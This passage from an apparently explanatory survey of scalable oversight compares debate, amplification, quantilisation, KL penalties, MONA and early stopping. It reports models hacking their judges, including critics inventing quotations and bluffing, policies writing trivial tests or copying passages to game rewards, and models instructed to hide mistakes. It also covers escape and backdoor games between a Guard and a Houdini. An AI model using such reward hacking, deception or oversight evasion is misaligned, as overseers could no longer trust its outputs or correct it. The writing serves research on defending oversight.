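The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic relied mainly on bluffs when it faced the weakened judge in two-turn debates. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. When the proposer was allowed a rebuttal, it responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had in two-turn debates, so the exchange improved its decisions even though it didn't improve either player's later turns.

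### Instructions to deceive

The researchers also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad initial behaviour. They told the proposer to solve each problem, hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a convincing wrong answer. At first it obeyed, though sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

The policy gradually learned to ignore the instruction during training, and its peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level both with and without a critic. This probably happened because a correct solution was an easier way to win than a well-disguised error. In the lone-judge runs, the policy then learned to hack the judge as usual. With a weakened judge, this hacking took longer to develop than in ordinary runs, perhaps because the policy spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction.

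In another run with the weakened judge, both players had instructions to deceive. The proposer still became more accurate, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it. Whenever the proposer was right, the critic was rewarded for bluffing as instructed, so training did not discourage the bluffing.

This is a relatively mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say, because a model can easily stop following a prompt to give wrong answers when following it reduces reward. A model with a hidden goal from earlier training might give correct answers during debates and keep the goal.

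### Does the critic need to learn?

Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was enough on most questions. Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a frozen critic did no better than a lone judge, and concluded that the critic has to train with the proposer. Their evidence is thin because they describe these runs as preliminary and give few details. But there are good reasons why the two results might differ.

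Best-of-n selects an answer separately for each question, but a policy in training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks and exploit it across questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a related set-up in *RLAC*. Their critic proposes one specific way an output may fail, such as a test case that a program may not pass, and an external tool checks the claim. The critic earns a reward only if the failure is real.

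With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid the critic's usual tests. When the critic was also trained, the share stayed above 39%. The policy's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

A second task, writing short biographies, shows that the headline figure can be misleading. A model trained against a frozen critic got a slightly larger share of its facts right than one trained against a learning critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but it did so by saying less, averaging about 18 correct facts per biography compared with about 22.

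Averaging may also explain part of the disagreement. For its unoptimised critic, Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's score over as many as 50 critiques of each solution. In the training runs, each solution received only one critique, so a weak or unlucky critique could decide the whole reward, when it would have had little effect on an average.

A frozen critic may therefore be adequate for choosing among finished answers but not for a long training run. Training against a frozen critic with several critiques per solution would test this, but none of these experiments did so. A developer who wants to save resources could update the critic occasionally and watch whether the share of valid objections drops between updates.

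### Why the judge held up in one experiment

The other conflict is over the judge's accuracy, which fell sharply in the experiment by Wells and colleagues but held up in the main debate runs by Kenton and colleagues. Speaking order can't fully explain this, because the critic spoke last in both. At least three other differences could matter.

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is in their word limits. Kenton and colleagues saw the critic dominate in preliminary runs without a word limit, so the two experiments may show the same game with and without an effective limit on length. The other experiment capped each player's output at 768 tokens, but this left more room for a critique and also restricted the proposer's reasoning.

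The difficulty of the problems also matters. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen policy could already solve most of its dataset, and they think this is why its developers had to limit its reasoning. When 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only with valid objections can win at most 5% of debates, so almost all the remaining reward comes from attacking correct solutions. When a third of solutions are wrong, careful criticism is rewarded much more often.

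The judges also differed in ability. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the judge was above some capability threshold, and an 8-billion-parameter model may have fallen below it. The weakened version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite somewhat supports this explanation. It was easily swayed even though the critic had a word limit, and its verdicts in two-turn debates were less reliable than the full model's.

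The judge is more likely to fail when it is weak, when the critic is unrestricted, and when most answers are correct. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. It is safer for developers to assume that the judge will fail.

### Warning signs

Some signs of judge hacking are visible without knowing the correct answers. In training with a lone judge, the judge's visible responses shrank from an average of about 3,000 words to 500 as its checks became more superficial. Response length is therefore worth recording, and solutions are worth searching for any mention of the judge, the critic or the reward. Other signs are bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors in critiques, and a critic that never concedes.

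The players' win rates are harder to interpret. A critic that wins nearly every debate is probably exploiting the judge, but a steady win rate does not prove that training has stabilised, because both players may be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched players from different checkpoints against each other. Proposers from later checkpoints did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics from later checkpoints did better against a given proposer until about 25%. After that, the results were fairly stable and showed no sign that the players were cycling through old tactics.

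Researchers can also check for judge hacking with a second judge that plays no part in training. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under their own judge with those under GPT-4o. The two correlated at 0.98 for debaters at different stages of training, but at only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned to please one judge. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the judges may share a blind spot.

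Reward on held-out questions can rise even when a model is learning to fool the judge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from reference answers did. A trick that fools a judge tends to work on any question, while mathematical skill is more specific. The difference was larger when models trained on only a fifth of the problems. Developers who look for overfitting by comparing training and held-out rewards could therefore miss judge hacking entirely.

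The remaining checks need a labelled sample:

- How often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, recorded separately. A lone judge usually fails by accepting too much, but a judge under pressure from a critic may fail by rejecting too much.
- Whether correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. If the difference is shrinking towards zero, the proposer is losing its reason to be right.
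- What share of critiques identify a real error. A person or a tool has to check the claim itself, since a critic can reach the right verdict for a false reason.
- Whether answers are becoming shorter or less informative. A policy can avoid criticism by leaving out anything a critic might attack.

For tasks without reference answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest running the experiment with smaller models and treating the verdicts of a stronger judge, which takes no part in training, as the correct answers. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and a developer training its most capable model will have no stronger judge to use.

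## Limiting how far training may move the model

Without a better judge to consult, a developer may not notice when judge hacking starts. As a precaution, the developer can limit training in advance, either by keeping the policy close to behaviour they already trust or by narrowing what can earn a reward. Developers can add such limits to direct judging, amplification or debate. Kenton and colleagues, for example, limited the number of words critics could use. Every limit also blocks some real improvement, and some limits only lead the policy to exploit the judge in a different way.

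### Quantilisation

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of answers, such as those people would give, ranks them by the judge's score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, it gives a random answer from the top-scoring tenth, whereas a maximiser would give the highest-scoring answer. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. To illustrate the problem with maximising, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

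Let p(x) be the trusted probability of an answer x, and let h(x) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. The quantiliser gives each answer in the top fraction with probability p(x)/q and never gives the others. Therefore

expected harm = Σ (p(x)/q)·h(x) over the top fraction ≤ (1/q)·Σ p(x)·h(x) over all answers.

The final sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so quantilising multiplies that harm by at most 1/q. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which answers are harmful or what mistakes the judge makes. Suppose one in a million plans made by human traders would cause a crash. Even if the judge ranks all of these plans at the top, so that a maximiser would always pick one, a quantiliser with q = 1% picks one at most once in 10,000 times.

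In the earlier pool of 100 answers, the judge ranked one persuasive mistake above 60 correct answers. A quantiliser with q = 50% gives a correct answer 98% of the time. At q = 10% this falls to 90%, and at q = 1% the quantiliser always gives the persuasive mistake.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because the chance that a particular answer appears among n draws is at most n times its probability in a single draw. Repeated rounds of selection and training weaken both guarantees, so the trusted distribution has to stay fixed while the policy changes.

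The main limitation of quantilisation is that it cannot make good answers more common relative to mistakes that score higher. Suppose one in 1,000 answers from the trusted source solves a hard problem, while one in 100 only seems to solve it but scores higher. The best choice of q is then 1.1%, which still gives a correct answer only one time in 11. The method works best when the trusted source already gives good answers fairly often, which is least likely on the problems where developers most want a stronger model.

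The bound also applies to only one answer at a time. At the limit in the example, a system that makes 10,000 trades would cause about one crash on average. Some trades are harmless when one person makes them but damaging when thousands of copies of a model make them on the same day, and figures based on individual traders would not include that damage.

Wei Dai suggested quantilisation to Saunders as an alternative to maximising an overseer's ratings. It would weaken the pressure to exploit the overseer's mistakes, but the developer would still have to choose q, the top-rated fraction of actions to sample from, without knowing how common those mistakes are.

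### KL penalties

RLHF usually includes a softer limit, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training maximises

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the judge's score, π the policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β). Applied to the pool of 100 answers, this gives the following results.

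| β | KL in nats | Average judge score | Accuracy | Chance of the persuasive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 76% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 87% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 82% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 2.83 | 0.88 | 29% | 71% |

A moderate penalty helps, but one cannot tell from the judge's score which value is moderate. The penalty also protects less than a quantiliser at the same KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 50% also moves the policy 0.69 nats, but it gives the persuasive mistake only 2% of the time, compared with 17% under the penalty. KL divergence averages the change over all answers, so one answer can become far more common if the rest barely move, whereas a quantiliser caps the increase for every answer.

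Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence from the original model can fail badly if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the judge overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, and training raises the share of such answers to 1/t. The average score then rises by at least 1 point, although nearly all the model's answers are the same as before. The table compares the KL divergence in this case with that in a light-tailed case, where the original probability is e^(−t).

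| Overrated by more than | New share of such answers | KL with heavy tails | KL with light tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 points | 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 points | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

With heavy tails, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by giving a more overrated answer less often. This holds for a gain of any size, so no KL limit above zero caps the judged reward that a policy can get without improving. With light tails, a policy in this example has to move at least 0.31 nats to gain 1 point.

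Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Judge hacking violates the independence condition, because the largest errors occur on particular kinds of wrong answer. In the pool of 100 answers, every score lies between 0 and 1, so the errors can't be heavy-tailed, but accuracy still collapses when β is small.

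The reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly seemed to have light-tailed scores. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would move about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 points. This suggests that extreme errors were not a practical problem for those models, though light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Developers can rule out the extreme case by using a judge whose scores have a maximum, as a share of votes does.

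A KL penalty can also change how the policy exploits the reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using passages found by a search. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that the passages supported, so the model could earn it easily by copying a passage. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the refusal rate more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and emptier.

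### Restricting the answers

A developer can also remove unwanted answers before the judge compares them. Saunders's restrictions on debate, which limit debaters to a fixed library of statements or to direct quotations from a human text, could apply to approval-based amplification. An automatic check can enforce either rule, which prevents a policy from earning a reward by inventing a strange string of words that fools the judge.

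People can check every statement in a library, but not every combination of them. With 1,000 statements, there are 10¹⁵ possible five-statement arguments, and a misleading one can consist entirely of true statements. A library also can't contain a discovery that nobody has made. The rule is therefore better suited to routine decisions, such as choosing among approved repairs for a bridge, than to research.

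Quotations allow more answers, but they guarantee only that someone wrote the words. The models in *Copying Is Not Grounding* earned rewards with sentences that were faithful to the source but often not useful. A developer who requires quotations should ask the judge separately whether the quotations answer the question.

A model that imitates Saunders's sceptical judge could also help by discarding anything unlike its training data. Saunders said he hadn't worked out the details and that the idea might fail in some obvious way. One likely failure is that a persuasive mistake can seem easy to understand, as the wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges did.

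A stricter judge rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured this tradeoff by changing how readily a model judge rewarded answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions. With one pairing of Qwen models, the strictest setting cut the wrong answers that training introduced from 19.4 to 0.8 per 100 questions, but raised the number of correct answers that went unrewarded from 0.1 to 23.3.

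The researchers also looked at new questions where the policy knew the answer but the judge would have rejected it. After training with the strictest judge, the policy declined to answer these questions 24 percentage points more often than a model that had trained without a judge and declined equally often overall. With the most lenient setting, the difference was 1 point. Rejecting whatever a judge doesn't understand can therefore teach a stronger model to withhold what only it knows.

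### Giving later answers more scrutiny

Saunders's idea of examining later answers more thoroughly works only if the judge's error rate falls quickly. In the earlier example, the error rate for the kth sample was 1%/k², which kept the total risk low. If the rate were 1%/k instead, the expected number of accepted mistakes would reach 0.05 after 100 samples and 0.14 after a million, and it would keep growing.

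The work required depends on how quickly effort reduces errors. If the judge has to work twice as long to halve their error rate, the kth sample needs k² times the original effort. Judging 100 samples then takes as much work as judging about 338,000 at the original standard, or more than 56,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Independent checks would make the idea practical. If each extra check caught half of the remaining mistakes, 100 samples would need only about 1,150 checks. But repeated checks by one judge, or by similar models, are rarely independent.

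Judges can examine answers more carefully with less extra work if they concentrate on those about to influence the policy. For example, a quick check could reject most candidates, and a person could then examine only the winner. The basic problem remains, because the winner is also the answer most likely to have exploited the quick check.

### Myopic optimisation with approval

Most of these limits treat an answer as a single choice. An agent that acts over many steps can also use early steps to set up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because a reward at the end of a task reinforces the steps that led to it.

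Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this connection. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

and no later reward counts towards that step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose early steps look useful to the overseer.

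The clearest experiment in the MONA paper has two steps. A model writes tests for a programming problem, then earns a reward for writing a program that passes them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often wrote one trivial test, such as checking that an empty list gives 0, and then a program that always returned 0. The model did not develop this strategy under MONA.

Suppose, for example, that the overseer scores thorough tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8, and that the programs written afterwards earn 0.6 and 1 respectively. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is higher, 1.8 against 1.5. MONA trains the first step on the overseer's score alone, so it favours thorough tests.

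David Lindner, who worked on MONA at Google DeepMind, said on a podcast with Daniel Filan in 2025 that a model trained this way can still exploit its overseer within one step, for example by telling people what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a special case for every test input, and the researchers had to add a length penalty to prevent this. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to detect and fix, because a single step gives the model fewer ways to mislead its overseer and keeps it closer to situations people understand.

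Filan objected that if the overseer scored tests only for correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones. Lindner agreed that MONA would then depend on the model not already preferring trivial tests. The researchers had told a language model to rate correctness, but it probably also favoured thorough tests, and they did not try a rater that scored correctness alone. Lindner considers the rater they used a fair stand-in for a person, who would find it odd to see the same trivial test every time. The same rater failed to prevent the trick under ordinary training, so the myopic objective made a difference. But the experiment worked partly because the first step of the bad plan looked slightly worse.

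Another objection, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that overseers may approve a plan that looks better than it is. For example, an overseer who approves the opening paragraph of a book has to imagine how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller and doesn't notice that it would be propaganda, approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. MONA therefore moves much of the optimisation pressure from the final outcome to the overseer's forecast. This helps only when people find the preparations for a trick suspicious rather than attractive.

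MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a plan whose early steps seem pointless to the overseer, even if the plan works. MONA also suits agents better than it suits debate. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic praised a solution and then condemned it in its final turn. Myopic training would give the praise no credit for the later win. But if it were applied to every turn, it would also stop rewarding a proposer's first answer for surviving criticism, and that reward is the main purpose of debate training.

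### Early stopping

Stopping early needs no change to the reward, but the judge's score doesn't show when to stop. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the distance at which quality peaks, but fitting its coefficients requires measuring true quality.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reward, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising, to 72%.

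The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training answer. Such checks are a practical way to decide when to stop training if a stronger judge exists, although picking the highest-scoring of 30 checkpoints is a mild form of best-of-n optimisation against that judge.

A labelled sample avoids that problem but can be too noisy to show a gradual decline. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a real fall of 1 point could easily go unnoticed. Asking the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the noise. Overall accuracy can also hide losses on particular questions. The inherited refusals in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* did not show up in accuracy or in how often the model declined to answer. Developers should therefore also track which of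 the starting policy's correct answers become wrong answers or refusals under the new policy.

### Rubric dropout

Rubric dropout is meant to make late training less damaging when nobody knows where to stop. At each training step, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward. They used the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question, which kept the comparison between answers fair. The judge already scored every criterion in one call, so the change required no extra calls.

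A policy that has learned one trick, such as opening with a tidy list to satisfy "well-organized", earns a less dependable reward when criteria are randomly left out. Suppose one answer beats its rivals on a single criterion worth 4 points, and another beats them on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always 0 or 4, while the second answer's lead has half the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

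The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Dropout | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout had little effect on the peak scores, so a developer who could identify the peak would gain little from using dropout. It reduced the decline after the peak but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

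Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same trick, independent 50% dropout removes both a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half of the time, and this version did better on both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because these were the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

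Randomly dropping criteria can't help with a flaw that affects how the judge scores all of them. A policy that learns to sound authoritative may score higher on every criterion, and dropping some would then not distinguish this from a real improvement.

### Penalties for known tricks

A policy penalised directly for one trick may respond with something worse. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained retrieval-based models on easily computed measures of word overlap, which stood in for the qualities that model judges score. The experiment tested a formatting penalty and a separate cleaning step, alone and together, with six matched random seeds. The penalty was meant to discourage gaming, but models copied passages word for word at a rate of 0.99 with it and 0.27 with cleaning alone.

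Copying hurt performance on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, where models trained with the standard version of this pipeline stated the correct answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% before training. A judge that only checked answers against the retrieved passages would have rated the copied text as highly faithful. One such judge gave no score to 28–41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original model's answers. An average score doesn't show how many answers went unscored, so missing scores need to be logged separately.

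In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, penalising copying directly had a different side effect, making the model decline most questions. Two model judges that compared whole answers did not prefer any of the standard fixes to the untrained model, although every fix had raised the reward. A method that separately credited sentences the model wrote itself did better than those fixes, but only matched the untrained model.

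Some tricks are not worth penalising. Nagori found that models which repeated the question inside tags stayed as accurate as before. Copying reduced accuracy when it replaced the answer, but when a model stated its answer first, the copied text only added clutter. Before adding a penalty, a developer should check whether the trick makes answers worse, then compare short runs with and without the penalty on labelled questions, counting refusals and empty answers as well as mistakes.

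## Comparing the designs by how hard they push on the judge

Developers can add a KL penalty or early stopping to any scheme, so these limits are no reason to choose one scheme over another. The five designs in the table also differ in what they reward and in whether anything stops a persuasive mistake from earning that reward.

| Design | Training target | Search allowed | What opposes a persuasive mistake | What must be true of the judge | Evidence |
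|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | The judge's approval of an answer | Any answer the policy can write | Nothing, unless the developer adds a limit | Rates correct answers above every wrong one the policy can find | Training runs with model judges and reward models |
| Consultancy | The judge's approval after a one-sided argument | Any answer, and any argument for it | Only the judge's own doubts and questions | As above, even after hearing the best case for a wrong answer | Many tests of consultants without training, and one training study |
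| Imitative amplification | The answer the amplified overseer would write | Whatever search the overseer does while writing it | The overseer need not read the model's attempt, so persuasion earns nothing | Can divide the task and do each step well | Training on demonstrations, but no full test of the scheme |
| Approval-based amplification | The amplified overseer's highest rating | Any answer the policy can write | Helpers' answers to the overseer's sub-questions | Rates answers accurately with help from models that also seek high ratings | RLHF inside a task tree, but no measurement of judge hacking there |
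| Debate | The judge's verdict after criticism | Any answer, criticism or reply within the rules | A critic that earns a reward for defeating the answer | Can tell valid objections from false ones | Training runs with model judges; human judges only with debaters not trained against them |

Consultancy is the least promising design because it exposes the judge to persuasion without an opposing argument. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate as the consultants improved.

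In both approval-based amplification and debate, a judge assesses answers with help from models in training. The two designs differ mainly in what the helpers are rewarded for. In amplification, each helper learns to give the answer that would rate highest if its sub-question were the main question. No helper gains anything by looking for a mistake deep in the tree of sub-questions, so such a mistake might never come up in training. In debate, every reply serves one side of the dispute, so the critic has a reason to lead the judge to the weakest point.

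In a debate, the opponent can also become more capable as the policy does, whereas a KL penalty doesn't improve with the policy. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than constrained optimisation to keep working on more capable models, because it uses the policy's own capabilities to help the judge.

### The pool of 100 answers again

The earlier pool had 60 correct answers that the judge scored 0.7, 39 plainly wrong ones at 0.3 and one persuasive mistake at 0.95. A model that perfectly imitates the source of these answers is right 60% of the time, however long it trains. If the overseer instead draws four answers, keeps the one it scores highest and trains the model to imitate it, accuracy is 94%, the same as when a lone judge picks the best of four.

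For debate, suppose a critic writes a new critique each time an answer is drawn. Nine times in ten, it exposes the persuasive mistake, and the score drops to 0.3. It leaves the other scores alone. A single draw then has a 0.001 chance of being a persuasive mistake that survives criticism, and accuracy is

0.999ⁿ − 0.399ⁿ.

A harsher critic also talks the judge out of half the correct answers, lowering their scores to 0.3 as well. If the judge breaks ties at random, accuracy is

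0.999ⁿ − 0.399 × 0.699ⁿ⁻¹.

For consultancy, suppose the consultant's arguments raise one in ten of the plainly wrong answers to 0.95 and leave the correct ones at 0.7.

| What selects the answer | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge | 94% | 90% | 37% |
| Judge who hears a consultant | 80% | 61% | 1% |
| Judge who hears a critic | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| Judge who hears a harsh critic | 86% | 97% | 90% |

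With the harsh critic, the result is worse than a lone judge's up to n = 6 and better from n = 7. The critic discards a few correct answers, which matters a lot when there are only four to choose from but hardly at all when there are 100. A developer who tested this critic only under light pressure would wrongly reject it.

Even the good critic mostly delays the decline. With it, the selected answer becomes less likely to be correct than a random one at n = 511 instead of n = 51.

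These figures assume that every draw gets its own critique, so each draw is a new chance for the critic to miss the persuasive mistake. If the critic instead always missed it on one question in ten and always caught it on the rest, accuracy would settle at 90% as n grew. Averaging the judge's score over many critiques of each answer would push accuracy towards 100%, because the persuasive mistake would average 0.365, while correct answers would average 0.5 even with the harsh critic.

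The critic's success rate is invented, and it largely determines the result. If the critic exposed the persuasive mistake only half the time, accuracy at n = 100 would be 61%. False objections can also make valid ones less effective. When Arcadia Alignment turned off its critics' private reasoning to save money, the critics often raised several false objections before a valid one, and by then the judge had become suspicious.

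The pool can't show which design would work best in practice. It holds the scores fixed, but amplification is supposed to improve the overseer, and training changes both debaters. It also doesn't model an overseer who can work out a new answer from its parts, and that ability is the main reason to use imitative amplification.

### How much more the truth earns

Most experiments compare schemes by the judge's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) explains why this can mislead, using the extreme case of a judge who believes any answer a model gives. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be very accurate. But the scheme would give the model no reason to be truthful, because the judge would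 believe a lie just as readily.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, requires running the scheme twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for a false one. The measure is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where each p is the probability the judge gives to the answer the model argued for in that run. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, it is zero. Like Youden's J, it measures how much better the truth does than a falsehood.

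The experiment used 100 GSM8K problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the agents were more capable models, some with calculators. The reported scores use squared errors instead of logarithms and can range from −2 to 2.

| Scheme | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

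Debate scored highest, but only modestly above the lone judge. When the judge sees the same material in both runs, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge assigns to the correct answer. That puts p at about 81% for the lone judge and 85 to 86% for debates in which both sides spoke at the same time.

The very low scores for consultancy are harder to explain. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute them to the judge's conversation with the consultant, since a single argument without questions lowered scores far less. But the prompts also differed. Consultants were allowed to use incorrect arguments and told only to convince the judge, while the models that gave a single argument received the debate prompt, which told them to expect an opponent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, preliminary tests found that letting the judge question a consultant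 had no significant effect on accuracy. The consultant chose its own answer in those tests, so the low scores may come more from forcing consultants to lie than from the conversation.

An average can also hide the answers that optimisation will find. In the pool of 100, correct answers score 0.7 and wrong ones average 0.32, but the one persuasive mistake scores 0.95. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at worst cases, which would make the benchmark much more relevant to training.

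### Oversight across a capability gap

A scheme that works today may fail when the policy is much more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

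1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings in that game. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

They then related these ratings to general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, the rating in a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to play properly, rises in a straight line, then levels off when more ability no longer helps. If g is general ability, g₁ and g₂ are the two turning points and E₁ is the lowest rating, the rating between the turning points is

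E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where α is the gain in the game for each point of general ability. They call the whole curve a double ReLU.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who benefits from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer | Both, but the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
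| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both, but Houdini much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | The Guard, but not Houdini | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate of the games in this work, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, but its 51.7% is barely better than chance. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed in half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, debaters with greater general ability were no better at defeating the judge, probably because their opponents were more capable too.

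More capable models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

The success rates are estimates for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The developer chooses the number of steps, and every step must succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. The whole process then succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two and 33% with four. With eight steps the rate falls to 27%, because the added chances to fail outweigh the greater safety of each step.

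Engels and colleagues prompted their models to deceive but did not train them to win, so their results show how a capability gap affects oversight before any optimisation against the judge. Such optimisation would probably make oversight worse. The most capable model dated from early 2025, the debate experiment used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and none of the games is a form of amplification.

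The best scheme may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a protocol in which two models work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. It outperformed debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did worse than debate with two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can check an agreed line of reasoning more easily than settle a sophisticated dispute. The comparison across judges covers only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. If training rewarded agreement, both models could learn to agree on the same persuasive mistake, so the protocol needs testing under optimisation pressure before anyone uses it as a reward.

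### Hubinger's eleven proposals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared schemes by argument alone, before any of these measurements existed. Six of the eleven are forms of amplification, including recursive reward modelling, and one is debate. The other four include training a model only on science and mathematics, and studying what a predictive model has learned without letting it act.

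He assessed each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training target is good, and inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues it. Training competitiveness is whether a developer could adopt the scheme without losing its lead over rivals. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would be useful enough to replace less safe ones.

The target of imitative amplification looked good for the reasons already described, but Hubinger doubted that the method could do everything people want. For example, a tree of people might not reproduce a flash of insight. Approval-based amplification could find ideas that no person would have produced, since people often recognise a good idea more easily than they think of one, but it could also find ideas that merely sound good. Hubinger noted that if such ideas take a long time to fail, approval-based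 amplification will at first look much more useful than it is.

He thought debate had the strongest theoretical case for being useful. With cross-examination, ideal debaters can convince a limited judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. He added that this result might make little difference in practice, because no real debater is ideal.

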